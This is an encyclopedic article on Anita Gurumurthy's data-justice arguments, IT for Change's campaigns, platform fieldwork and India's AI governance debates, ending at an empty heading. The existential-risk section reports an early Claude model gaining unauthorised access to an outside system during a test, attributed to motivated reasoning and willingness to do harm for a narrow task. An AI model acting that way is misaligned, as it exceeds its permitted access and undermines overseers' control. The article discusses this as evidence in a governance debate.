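# Anita Gurumurthy on Data Justice and the Governance of AI

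## Anita Gurumurthy's work and the organisations she works through

Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru, India. She writes and campaigns on the governance of data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence from feminist and Global South perspectives. (The Global South is the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.)

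She argues that AI governance should settle who owns data and AI and who gains from them. A few very large companies, mostly American and often called Big Tech, own the main platforms, clouds and AI models and profit from data about people who get little in return. Rules against bias, privacy breaches and unsafe products may improve an AI system, but they don't change who owns it, and poorer countries still depend on foreign firms. She wants governments and communities to set the terms on which others use data about them, and she wants international rules to leave them free to do so.

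In *Anita Gurumurthy*, her directory entry for the A+ Alliance, a feminist AI network, Gurumurthy argues that fairness in AI requires equality of outcomes. Technical tests of AI systems check only for equality of opportunity. For instance, a lending model might apply the same rule to every applicant and still refuse most women because few of them hold land in their own name. She also states in the entry that corporate control of AI is already displacing women's livelihoods in farming and dairy, but gives no figures.

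### From gender and technology to AI

IT for Change registered as a not-for-profit society in 2000 under the law of the Indian state of Karnataka. Gurumurthy's early subject was women and information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as phones, computers and the internet. She wrote the overview report *Gender and ICTs* for BRIDGE, a programme on gender and development at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. Gurumurthy (2004) asked who benefits from ICTs and who directs their course, while the mainstream view was that they had only technical implications. She argued that existing power relations decide who enjoys the benefits. Her goal was to transform the system itself, because getting more women online would not be enough. She now makes much of the same argument about AI.

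The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began in 2003, let civil society groups press such arguments on governments. IT for Change has worked on the later WSIS reviews largely through coalitions. Just Net Coalition's *Contribution to the CSTD ten-year review of the implementation of WSIS outcomes*, for example, contains comments on the review event of June 2014. In March 2024, IT for Change and its partners held a strategy meeting in Penang, Malaysia, on what should follow WSIS. When the twenty-year review reached a draft text, the Global Digital Justice Forum submitted its views and listed Gurumurthy as the contact.

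Meanwhile, her research had moved to digital platforms. She was principal investigator of an IT for Change project in which researchers from several parts of the world produced twelve studies. By 2019 she was publishing on AI. Her organisation's field research came to include online violence against women and the working lives of people who find jobs through apps.

According to IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team* page, she belongs to the Working Group on Data Governance of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, and is a visiting fellow at the UN University's institute for global health. She co-led the digital transformation track of the T20, the think-tank group that advises the G20 governments, under the Brazilian and South African presidencies. She has also served in a group, listed as having ten members on TNI's *Anita Gurumurthy* page, that advised the UN Secretary-General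 on technology. In February 2026 she spoke in Delhi around the India AI Impact Summit, on a plenary panel about Global South leadership in AI governance, according to IT for Change (2026). She also joined a panel on "red lines", the uses of AI that governments should rule out. CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), a bulletin from an Indian consumer-policy organisation, reports broad agreement there that such limits must be measurable and that a single global treaty remains distant. These posts and panels show that officials and policy institutes listen to her, but not whether any government has changed a rule because of her.

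### IT for Change, its funders and Nandini Chami

IT for Change describes its strategy as framing the debate, advocating policies and demonstrating working models on the ground. The working models are easy to overlook in the UN submissions. Researchers at Loughborough University, whose Indian partner was IT for Change, say it promotes free and open-source software in schools and has a field office, Prakriye, in the city of Mysuru, where staff and local communities try out other ways of using media and communication technology. Much of that work is with women and adolescent girls.

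Nandini Chami, the deputy director, regularly writes with Gurumurthy. She trained in urban and rural community development at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, works on digital rights and the political economy of women's rights, and also supports the Mysuru office. They have written together since at least *Gender equality in the information society* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2014), a literature review with policy recommendations. Ideas attributed to Gurumurthy alone may come from co-written work, often with Chami and sometimes with several colleagues.

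The funding comes from several sources. Britain's Department for International Development paid for the 2014 review. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a left-wing German political foundation, supported a field study of platform workers by IT for Change and the National Law School of India University, according to IT for Change's *Nandini Chami* page. The Gates Foundation's *IT For Change* (2020) page lists a grant of $100,239 over sixteen months for policy and gender advice on the design of digital programmes. An organisation that criticises Big Tech has therefore taken money from a foundation built on a Microsoft fortune, and from another whose politics are close to its own. Readers of the platform-work study in particular would want to know who funded it, though funding does not settle whether a finding is right.

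### The coalitions and the magazine

IT for Change usually works with other organisations at the UN. It is a founding member of the Just Net Coalition, a global civil society network that formed in February 2014 and adopted *The Delhi Declaration* (2014), a call for democratic governance of the internet as social infrastructure. Five years later, the coalition launched its *Digital justice manifesto* (2019) in Berlin. The manifesto's sixteen principles go much further into economics. The coalition wants countries to decide for themselves about data crossing their borders, governments to treat key digital infrastructure as a public utility, and the global digital monopolies to be broken up.

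The Global Digital Justice Forum brings together development organisations, digital rights networks, feminist groups, trade unions and cooperatives, with IT for Change as its secretariat. It has been the main channel for submissions on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

Feminist Digital Justice is a joint project of IT for Change and DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a network of feminists from the Global South. IT for Change's *Feminist Digital Justice* page lists seven issue papers and a March 2023 declaration by a working group of 36 people. Gurumurthy wrote one of the papers alone and two with others. IT for Change and DAWN also collaborate on Bot Populi, an online magazine that covers digital questions from a social justice and Global South perspective. Gurumurthy has written there mostly with Chami, according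 to the magazine's *Anita Gurumurthy* page.

These bodies overlap heavily. The Global Digital Justice Forum counts the Delhi Declaration, the Manifesto and the feminist declaration among its members' earlier work. When three of these bodies make the same demand, that is evidence of a wide alliance, but little evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently.

### Free Basics

A dispute over free internet access in India shows how Gurumurthy and her colleagues argue. In 2015, Facebook and the operator Reliance Communications began offering Indian phone users free data for selected websites and services, a practice known as zero-rating. Users had to pay for the rest of the internet. Facebook launched the service as Internet.org and renamed it Free Basics that September. The company argued that free access to part of the internet would bring poor people online and lead them to the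 whole of it, and reported supporting data from more than 35 countries. Opponents appealed to net neutrality, the principle that a network operator should treat all content alike. According to a University of Washington account, some activists took up the slogan "poor internet for poor people".

In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public whether operators should be free to charge different prices for different content. IT for Change replied that they should never be, even for a short promotion. *ITfC's submissions to the TRAI consultation paper* (2016) argues that operators can charge subscribers only so much for a connection, while dominant platforms will readily pay for preferential access to those subscribers. Once operators earn from platforms, both have reason to keep the arrangement, and smaller rivals cannot match it. Schools, clinics, trade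 and government were all moving online, so unequal treatment of content would affect each of them. IT for Change concluded that TRAI had to act in advance, because nobody could undo the practice once whole sectors had come to depend on it.

IT for Change based this prediction on incentives and did not cite a country where the slide had already happened. Facebook's figures came from the company itself.

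IT for Change objected to a company choosing what poor people could see, not to free access itself. It proposed requiring operators, as a condition of their licences, to give every citizen a basic quota of data that worked across the entire internet. The government might cover some of the early losses from its fund for universal telecom service. TRAI would also list emergency and other essential public services for every operator to carry free.

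TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, dated 8 February 2016, forbade operators to charge different prices for data depending on its content, or to make any deal with another party that had the same effect. Operators could still discount data that worked for all content. They could also charge less for access to emergency services and during grave public emergencies. The ban did not cover closed networks that do not use the internet, unless an operator used one to evade it. An operator that broke the rules faced a penalty of 50,000 rupees a day, up to five million rupees, and an order to withdraw the tariff.

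TRAI's reasons were close to some of IT for Change's. It said that most Indians were not yet online and that an operator's selection of content would shape what new users knew of the world. It also asked how people who could not afford the internet would later move from the free part to paying for the whole. But the ban should not be credited to IT for Change, because a much larger campaign, Save the Internet, had already sent TRAI over a million emails in an earlier consultation, and 42 organisations and institutions responded to the one on pricing. Facebook's users sent 1.35 million messages from a template, and TRAI rebuked the company for turning a consultation into an orchestrated poll.

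After the victory, Gurumurthy and Chami (2016), in *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, examined the 23 counter-comments that parties had filed in reply to each other, 16 against differential pricing and seven for it. They found that the two camps did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of the market. Save the Internet, the loudest opponent of Free Basics, had earlier circulated a template email declaring that internet services needed no new regulation. Eleven of the 16 opponents wanted universal access even for people who could not pay, but TRAI had not decided that question. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore read the ruling as protecting consumer choice in a market without establishing a right to access. They also noted that by May 2016 TRAI was consulting on free data from internet platforms, provided telecom operators did not act as gatekeepers.

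Their criticism on access is fair, because banning one kind of cheap connection doesn't get anyone online. But IT for Change had filed a response in the consultation, so the paper is also a participant's account, and 23 documents cannot represent some 2.4 million submissions. The paper does show how Gurumurthy differs from many digital rights groups, which mostly wanted the company and the state to leave the internet alone, while she wanted the state to provide it.

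### Data justice and who makes the rules

Data justice means fairness in who controls data, who gains from it and who is harmed by it, for groups and countries as well as individuals. Richard Heeks (2021) also uses the term, in *Delivering Urban Data Justice for “Smart Cities 2.0”*, for fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" as a result of urban data. Like Gurumurthy, he holds that unjust social structures produce unjust data practices, but he sets aside the more radical restructuring of cities and looks at incremental reforms, such as "living labs" in which users help to design services. Gurumurthy starts with the restructuring. In her usage, a city could represent every resident accurately in its data and still treat them unjustly if a foreign company kept the data and the income from it.

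A second dispute is over who should write the rules. In multistakeholder governance, companies, experts and civil society take part in rule-making or dialogue alongside governments. In multilateral governance, governments make the rules together, usually through the UN or a treaty. The Global Digital Justice Forum rejects the version of the multistakeholder model in which all parties stand on an "equal footing". A company with a large policy staff can attend every meeting, and voters cannot remove it. In its 2023 submission to the UN, as summarised on IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* page, the Forum argued that this model has entrenched corporate power and that a new framework should recognise the legitimate role of governments.

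In a 2024 open letter, a group of people who build and run the internet warned the UN of a different danger. They said the draft Global Digital Compact might centralise governance and damage economies and societies. Governments also have a poor record of agreeing. A UN working group on how states should cooperate over internet policy met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 and, as IT for Change's *Internet Governance in India* concedes, could not agree on any recommendations. Gurumurthy's side is not purely multilateral. The Forum wants social movements to help set the agenda, and she sat on the High Level Committee of NetMundial+10, a multistakeholder meeting that Brazil hosted in 2024.

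Her case on AI rests on three kinds of material. The theoretical papers explain why control of data should turn into economic power, and readers can test them only by their reasoning and their fit with the facts. The field and case studies record what happened to particular workers, women and farmers, mostly in India, and their findings may not hold elsewhere. The close readings of UN and trade texts can establish what a clause permits or forbids, but governments often go beyond the wording when they apply it.

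## Her argument about data, power and AI

Gurumurthy and Chami set out their theory in *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*, a 2019 paper for the Indian office of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. They adapted it the same year for the civil society yearbook GISWatch, as *Radicalising the AI governance agenda*. They call AI governance a "wicked" problem because no single legal, ethical or technical fix will solve it, and they think the usual fixes don't address who owns data.

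### How data becomes economic power

Their argument starts with platforms. A company such as Amazon records every search, sale and delivery on its marketplace. By processing these records, it learns to stock warehouses, set prices and match buyers with sellers more efficiently than a firm without them. Gurumurthy and Chami call this advantage "intelligence capital". It tends to grow because a better service attracts more users, who generate more records.

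The company then keeps the data to itself. Gurumurthy and Chami call this enclosure, a word that recalls the fencing of common land. Even a competitor with good engineers may be unable to build a rival system, because it has no data to train one on. They argue that the same applies to countries. If foreign companies hold the records of a country's trade, farms and transport, its own firms cannot develop the AI that would move them into better-paid parts of the world economy. Those firms go on supplying raw data and cheap labour, and buy the finished systems from abroad.

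The GISWatch version cites as evidence a 2018 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which described a widening gap between a few big winners in global production and a large number of smaller companies and workers. The gap widened as platforms spread, but that doesn't establish that data caused it, because patents, cheap capital and company size could produce the same pattern.

Concentration also restricts what people can do with their lives. Gurumurthy and Chami use the economist Amartya Sen's phrase "equality of autonomy" to describe a society in which the ability and means to choose one's own course are widely spread. A shopkeeper who can reach customers only through one platform has lost some of that autonomy, even if the platform treats every shopkeeper alike.

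They therefore distinguish two kinds of injustice. Misrecognition is treating people unfairly because of an identity such as race, caste or gender. Maldistribution is dividing resources and gains unfairly. Removing bias from an AI system corrects misrecognition but doesn't change how the gains are divided.

In their farm example, readings of soil and climate identify nobody, so they count as non-personal data and privacy law does not cover them. A seed and fertiliser supplier that gathers such readings from every plot in a district can forecast a poor harvest before the farmers can, and raise the price of whatever they are about to need. The supplier has breached nobody's privacy, and its model may be unbiased. A more accurate model would weaken small farmers' bargaining position further. The example is hypothetical, so it shows a gap in the law but not how often suppliers exploit it.

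### What four debates leave out

*The Wicked Problem* applies this test to four debates on AI, beginning with human rights. Researchers at Harvard had mapped more than 32 sets of AI principles and found that privacy, fairness and freedom from discrimination came up throughout. Gurumurthy and Chami agree that such protections are necessary, but they argue that the main proposals, from the OECD's recommendation on AI to the Toronto Declaration by civil society groups, focus "exclusively" on misrecognition. This is an overstatement, since the OECD's principles begin with inclusive growth. Their main criticism still holds, because the OECD's text is not binding and does not require companies to share data or profits.

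In the debate on work, the standard advice to poorer countries was to retrain workers and encourage start-ups. Gurumurthy and Chami reply that many small gains in efficiency do not add up to development. Countries compete for the profitable positions in world production, and a country that lacks access to data will not win them by retraining workers. The debate leaves out economic self-determination, a country's ability to choose its own path.

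The debate on the public sphere concerns the algorithms that determine what people see online. By 2018 members of the European Parliament were calling for an audit of Facebook's profiling. The European Union is a large enough market to insist on one, but most countries in the Global South are not. Their citizens rely on the same platforms for basic communication and must accept the platforms' rules or do without the service. Gurumurthy and Chami want every country to have the right to inspect the algorithms that shape social life on its territory.

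The shorter version drops the fourth debate, on weapons. Gurumurthy raised the same concern that year in *Governance of data and artificial intelligence*, a chapter she wrote with Cecilia Alemany of the feminist network DAWN. They pointed to employees of large technology companies who had protested against states and corporations working together to weaponise cyberspace. A ban on one class of autonomous weapon would leave that partnership in place. By 2026 Gurumurthy and Chami were using "weaponisation" very broadly, to cover commercial spyware, secret state surveillance and troll armies, which makes the term less useful for deciding what a treaty should forbid.

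### The feminist form of the argument

Gurumurthy draws her standard of equality from feminist theory. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, a February 2026 email interview with the journalist Saumya Kalia, she and Chami read the Indian constitution's right to equality as a positive right, which requires the state to bring about equality, for instance through affirmative action, as well as refrain from discriminating. They want regulators to examine the "mode of production" behind AI systems as well as biased products. This includes who does the work, on what terms, and who bears the burdens.

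One of Alemany and Gurumurthy's examples shows why a better product may not be enough. On eBay, men received more money than women for similar goods. If that is because buyers offer women less, the gap would remain even after eBay removed every bias from its software.

The mode of production includes unpaid work. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), an IT for Change brief on a roundtable that Gurumurthy and Chami helped to design, traces the effects of a data centre's water and energy use. Where water runs short, women spend longer fetching it, and girls may leave school to help. The brief cites research on water conflicts near data centres in Santiago de Chile as evidence of the pressure on households, but it gives no source for girls leaving school, so that step is still a hypothesis. A test of the finished AI system would not detect any of these effects.

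### Giving countries control of data

Gurumurthy and Chami's main remedy is data sovereignty, the claimed right of a country or community to set the terms on which others collect, use and export data about it. They base it on the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. The declaration gives states both a right and a duty to make their own development policy. They reason that if data now determines which economies advance, a state without control over data cannot carry out that duty.

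Under the policies proposed in the GISWatch version, governments would build public data pools and compel private firms to give up exclusive rights over data of national importance. They would stop foreign companies from taking over data that belongs to a community, restrict data transfers abroad, and require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country (data localisation). Owners of essential AI patents would have to license them on fair terms, and governments would screen foreign investment in digital start-ups. A binding global agreement on data and AI would protect these policies from trade deals that guarantee free data flows.

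Alemany and Gurumurthy give the example of city transport, where a private platform would have to share critical data with public agencies, with safeguards for users' privacy. They don't expect individual consent to be enough, because nobody can keep track of every company that buys and resells their data. They would also tax a digital company where it has users and takes data, even if it has no office there.

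Localisation is the most disputed item on the list. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that a government can enforce the other measures only by asserting its jurisdiction over the data, through localisation and controls on transfers. "Only" is too strong, because a state can order a company that does business on its territory to hand over a copy of the data, wherever the servers are. American law has required this of American providers in criminal investigations since 2018. The better argument for localisation is that it gives a small country more bargaining power. A foreign company may ignore that country's orders, but this is harder to do when the server is within reach of its courts.

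### The case against data sovereignty

Economists object to the cost. In *The Costs of Data Localisation*, published in 2014 by a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, Matthias Bauer and colleagues estimated that a localisation rule covering the whole economy would reduce India's GDP by 0.8 per cent. Firms would pay more for data services and pass the cost on. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but local firms that rely on cheap foreign cloud services would clearly face some added cost.

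Gurumurthy and Chami call it a "myth" that national conditions on data would impede the global flow of information. They offer no estimate of their own, and their reply doesn't address the complaint about the price of computing. Alemany and Gurumurthy give a stronger answer, that rich countries once used industrial policy themselves and poorer ones need the same freedom. This is the old argument for protecting young industries, in which a country accepts higher costs now to gain an ability that pays off later. Such protection has worked in some countries and failed in many, usually because the protected firms never became competitive. Alemany and Gurumurthy also say that most developing countries lack good machine-readable data and the capacity to process it. Without that capacity, a country that localises data can store it but do little with it.

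The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê raised a political objection in their 2015 article *Data Nationalism*. When a government forces companies to store data within the country, its police and intelligence services can reach that data more easily. A journalist's or opposition activist's data may be safer on a foreign server.

Gurumurthy has acknowledged this danger from the start. Alemany and Gurumurthy warn that governments of every kind, including liberal democracies, can use records of what people read and "like" to punish them, with national security as the excuse. They want international standards that bind states as well as companies. According to IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, in August 2020 the organisation took a resolution for a framework law on digital rights to a session on surveillance at the Janta Parliament, a virtual people's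 assembly. In the interview with Kalia, Gurumurthy and Chami call for legislation that extends fundamental rights to AI, with new bodies to enforce it. These replies rest on the principle that a country's claim against foreign companies does not give its executive unchecked power over its citizens.

However, a government can pass a localisation rule in months, while an independent regulator and courts willing to restrain the security services take much longer to establish, so the rule may take effect before those safeguards exist. Gurumurthy and Chami themselves describe citizens' rights and the state's duties in India's AI policy as "weak and tenuous", so by their own account India lacks the safeguard their remedy depends on.

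A further objection is that data, unlike water or land, is non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same records at once without using them up. Restricting access wastes value because a hundred firms can train on one set of traffic records. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti found that society may gain from broad use of data, which counts against keeping it within borders. They also found that firms may hoard data for fear of being displaced, which is close to what Gurumurthy and Chami mean by enclosure. Non-rivalry therefore supports public data pools and compulsory sharing much better than it supports localisation.

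National control may also enrich a country's own elite. Initiate's *Beyond the North-South Fork on the Road to AI Governance* (2022), by a group that included Gurumurthy and Chami, acknowledges that North and South are not watertight categories. Gurumurthy and Chami told Kalia that development cannot mean more wealth for some and deeper inequality for others. Their definition therefore names communities as well as countries, but they have not settled who wins when a community and its government disagree.

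### From data to computing power

In February 2020, Gurumurthy's keynote at a leading conference on AI ethics was still about data ownership and data sovereignty. Chatbots trained on much of the public internet then changed the problem. *Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens* (2023) is part of the resulting shift from data to the whole AI industry. It shares its title with a roundtable that IT for Change and the Transnational Institute held in Amsterdam that June. A year later IT for Change submitted a policy brief on computing power to the G20's think-tank group, arguing that Big Tech largely controls the chips and clouds that large models need and asking the G20 for guidelines on access. In a companion brief, IT for Change and Data Privacy Brasil criticised companies for using trade secrets to close off training data.

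By April 2026, when Shobhit S. and Sanjay described the control a few firms have, they listed computing resources ahead of data, followed by skilled researchers and anti-competitive conduct. IT for Change has also promoted "local AI", meaning smaller, more energy-efficient systems that communities can shape themselves. These systems would be one way around the shortage of compute, at least for tasks that do not need the largest models.

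Data remains part of the argument, now as the material used to train AI. In the interview with Kalia, Gurumurthy and Chami say that companies built generative AI by plundering a knowledge commons, the shared stock of writing, art and traditional knowledge. They think lawyers have reduced this to a dispute over copyright exceptions. They want a binding international framework that treats training data as a commons, but admit that nobody yet knows how to get one.

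A data commons is in tension with data sovereignty, because a sovereign may exclude outsiders, while the members of a commons share a resource under common rules. Localisation, which keeps data within a country, also cannot take back text that companies have already copied. For generative AI, a claim on the models or on the income from them would do more than localisation.

Data is probably no longer the main source of advantage for the most capable models. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, one of which tracks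 how a company divides its compute and none of which tracks data.

Know-how about building AI has become valuable enough to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A government with an excellent public data pool would still lack the algorithms and the chips.

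Kaplan, however, is explaining why models improve from year to year, not what keeps newcomers out. Text may explain little of the progress because every leading laboratory already has a vast store of it, but a newcomer still needs that text. The 2019 theory was also about platforms, and a company that alone holds the records of a country's deliveries or harvests still has something that a better algorithm cannot replace. Intelligence capital therefore explains the position of a dominant marketplace or farm supplier better than that of a leading AI laboratory. The wider claim, that a few firms restrict access to what others need to compete, fits the laboratories well if it covers compute and know-how as well as data.

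### Existential risk and the safety of advanced AI

Gurumurthy has mostly made only brief remarks about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The chapter by Alemany and Gurumurthy opens with a quotation from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the common fear of computers becoming smart enough to seize power was misplaced, because they are "too stupid" and already run much of the world. The choice of quotation suggests that Alemany and Gurumurthy sympathize with this view, but the words are Domingos's, and the chapter itself is about markets, discrimination and democracy.

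*Reframing AI Governance* attacks the "myth of 'ungovernability'", the idea that AI is too strange or too fast for public institutions to control. It also criticises "product safety" approaches, in which a regulator checks an AI system much as it would check an appliance and leaves the industry's structure alone. It does not dismiss technical safety, since it also faults inattention to the risks of the models themselves.

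In the Kalia interview, Gurumurthy and Chami urge civil society to reject "long-termism", which they define as "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Philosophers instead use the word for the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Someone who holds that view may think an AI catastrophe unlikely, and people who care little about the distant future may still fear a catastrophe within ten years. Few safety researchers call disaster inevitable. They usually argue that the probability is high enough to justify precautions, and rejecting inevitability does not refute that argument.

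In the interview, Gurumurthy and Chami also ask for red lines on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They fear that malicious people could turn agents in banking or welfare against the public and keep entire systems under attack. They call one-off certification "partial at best and dangerous at worst", because harms often appear only after people start using a system. Many safety researchers would agree. Shobhit S. and Sanjay are more dismissive of the emphasis on "AI safety", which they write confines governance to technical and "often speculative" risks while existing inequalities continue.

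Safety researchers can reply that some of these risks are no longer speculative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. No malicious user was directing it. Anthropic had already disclosed three similar cases, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A publicly owned model trained in the same way could have the same faults. Redistributing data and compute would not remove them, and might spread such models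 more widely.

The incident also supports Gurumurthy's argument. The public knows about it because Anthropic searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case, which came to light only in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts, also conducted by the company, found nothing else as serious.

The laboratories don't claim that AI is ungovernable either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models become, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. In response, Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit itself to the limits.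 Gurumurthy has argued since 2019 that self-regulation by internet companies will not work, and she would want governments to set and enforce the limits.

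## What the field studies and India's experience show

If Gurumurthy and Chami are right, whoever holds a market's data should come to control the market. The largest body of fieldwork on this question is twelve studies that Gurumurthy directed between 2017 and 2019, funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Ten were case studies of platforms by sector, such as ride-hailing and food delivery in China or tourism in Indonesia, and two reviewed European and British law. The teams chose their own methods, mostly interviews and focus groups. Gurumurthy, Bharthur and colleagues (2019) then compared the results and identified common themes in *Platform Planet*.

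This design can show how a platform affects the people who rely on it, but not how often, because the teams did not measure the same things. The people who looked for common themes used a framework they had written themselves to guide their search.

### What platforms did to the people who used them

The main finding is that platforms earn an "intelligence premium", similar to what Gurumurthy and Chami call intelligence capital. When Booking.com arrived in Indonesia, it sent staff to photograph home-stays and sign them up, and the owners did well at first. Then other properties enrolled themselves, and every owner came to depend on the site's ranking for guests. MercadoLibre, a Latin American online marketplace, expanded into payments and then loans for its sellers. People without bank accounts gained access to credit, but small firms became more dependent on the company.

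Other cases fit less well. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, handled 20 to 25 million ride requests a day in 2017 but had still not made a net profit by 2019. Gurumurthy and colleagues attribute such losses to venture capital, which lets a platform lose money until its rivals give up. That is plausible, but if so, a smaller competitor may be held back more by a lack of cheap capital than by a lack of data, and interviews cannot separate the two effects.

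Two of the figures need careful interpretation. Researchers who mapped lodgings in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found over 70 per cent of them on TripAdvisor and 98.6 per cent on at least one platform, and called this almost complete dependence. But the higher figure includes Google, where a guesthouse can appear without getting any guests from the listing. The Uruguay researchers credited lending platforms with lower interest rates and wider access for small borrowers. *Platform Planet* presents the same platforms as gatekeepers, because one of them, Prezzta, turned down over 85 per cent of applications. Readers can't tell which description is right without knowing how many of the rejected applicants a bank would also have refused.

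Of the project's studies, the one Gurumurthy did with Deepti Bharthur fits her theory least well. They interviewed farmers, traders, officials and company heads about three Indian farm platforms: Ekgaon, a social enterprise; Ninjacart, a for-profit firm that links farmers to buyers; and e-NAM, the government's trading portal. Farmers had gained from Ekgaon and Ninjacart, but their experience of e-NAM was mixed, partly because traders were reluctant to use it. They had gained from Ninjacart even though its backers included Syngenta, a seed and pesticide multinational, which is very different from the hypothetical case of a supplier using soil data to exploit farmers. A young platform does have reason to treat people well until it dominates the market, as the Indonesian home-stay owners learned. But in 2019 that kind of harm to Indian farmers was still a prediction, and the public platform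 had not served them better than the private ones.

### Working for an algorithm

The evidence of harm is stronger for platform workers. In *There's no ghost in the machine!*, Sanjay, Chami and colleagues (2025) studied algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and discipline work. Gurumurthy is not a co-author. They interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers. Half the workers came from one Amazon warehouse at Manesar, near Delhi, and the rest delivered food, drove passengers or did household jobs through an app. The researchers found the workers through unions, the apps and other participants, so people with grievances may be over-represented.

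Warehouse workers said they were expected to make 1,200 scans an hour, or one every three seconds, while also loading the truck. Workers for Urban Company, a home-services app, said that once they let the app accept jobs for them, they had no easy way to stop for the day. Delivery workers for Zomato noticed that orders dwindled as they approached the number that would earn them a bonus.

Surveys larger than the 26 interviews support the general complaint. In a UNI Global Union survey with a sample of 1,838, four out of five Amazon warehouse workers who responded called their targets difficult or very difficult, though UNI, as a union federation, has an interest in the result. The research group Paigam surveyed 10,000 drivers and delivery workers, and over 68 per cent reported unexplained deductions from their pay.

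The suspicion about bonuses is harder to confirm. Sanjay and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately make their systems seem random to keep workers anxious. But a rider can see only that orders have stopped, not why, and competition from other riders chasing the same bonus would look much the same. The companies' dispatch records could settle the question, which is a good reason to make companies disclose them, but the motive remains unproven. The study's evidence about women is also limited outside warehouse work. A union organiser said that women with families earn less because they can't use automatic acceptance, but all five home-services workers in the sample were men.

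For *The Macro Frames of Microwork*, Gurumurthy, Zainab and Sanjay interviewed women who did small online tasks for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For those in small towns with upwardly mobile families, the need for money and their families' approval made this work the best choice available. It was still unfair, because the study also found that the platform held workers strictly to its rules and answered to nobody for its own conduct.

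### Online violence against women

For *Born digital, Born free?*, Gurumurthy, Vasudevan and Chami (2019) surveyed 881 female college students aged 19 to 23 in the southern states of Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and held 14 focus groups and 44 interviews. They found that 326 of the students had faced abuse, harassment or other unwanted behaviour online. Nine in ten of those 326 had faced it more than once, nearly 40 per cent had cut back their use of devices and deleted social media accounts, and only 10 per cent had gone to the police.

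The IT for Change summary is easy to misquote because its headings give figures for "respondents", with over three-quarters having faced trolling and over 80 per cent sexual harassment. Both figures must refer to the 326 women who reported abuse, since only 37 per cent of the sample reported any. Among all the women surveyed, about three in ten had faced online sexual harassment. That is still a large share, but a sample of college students in three southern states cannot represent all young Indian women.

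Sambasivan, Batool and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a study that Google's research arm lists among its publications. They spoke to 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, most of whom regularly faced online abuse. The women coped through informal channels, which is consistent with the low rate of police reports.

In *Profitable Provocations*, Gurumurthy and Dasarathy (2022) collected one week of tweets from late 2020 that mentioned 20 Indian women in politics, journalism and activism. Three coders sorted 30,460 tweets into 22 categories. All 20 women had received abuse. Muslim women, women seen as left-leaning and women in opposition parties received more than their share, and sneering jokes were far more common than threats. The coders agreed on only 40 per cent of tweets in a first test and 69 per cent in a second. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion,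 so the totals for single categories are rough. Gurumurthy and Dasarathy say the study is too small to measure how much abuse there is on Twitter.

Amnesty International India's *Troll Patrol India* (2020) drew on far more material. Its volunteers labelled 114,716 of seven million tweets that mentioned 95 women politicians around the 2019 election. Women in the opposition Congress party received 45.3 per cent more abusive or problematic tweets than women in the ruling BJP, and women in other parties received 56.7 per cent more, according to Scroll.in's *95 Indian women politicians received one million abusive Tweets in three months*. A second research team therefore found the same party pattern over a longer period.

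Gurumurthy and Dasarathy also argue that Twitter's design rewards abuse. Showing this requires comparing different ways of ordering the same feed, so counting tweets is not enough. Smitha Milli and colleagues later made that comparison with American users and found that Twitter's ranking showed them more angry and hostile political content than a chronological feed did. Their result supports the argument about design, though they did not study India or misogyny.

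The proposed remedy changed between the two Indian studies. In 2019 Gurumurthy and her co-authors wanted a new law on online sexual harassment, broader hate-speech offences and a duty of care for platforms. By 2022 Gurumurthy and Dasarathy wanted to move away from criminal punishment and make platforms liable, under an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The regulator's independence matters a great deal. In 2017 Thailand's broadcasting regulator threatened to ban advertising on platforms that failed to register, and some civil society groups feared an attack on free expression, as Supinya Klangnarong recounts in a paper for the *Platform Planet* project.

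### What a consultation can prove

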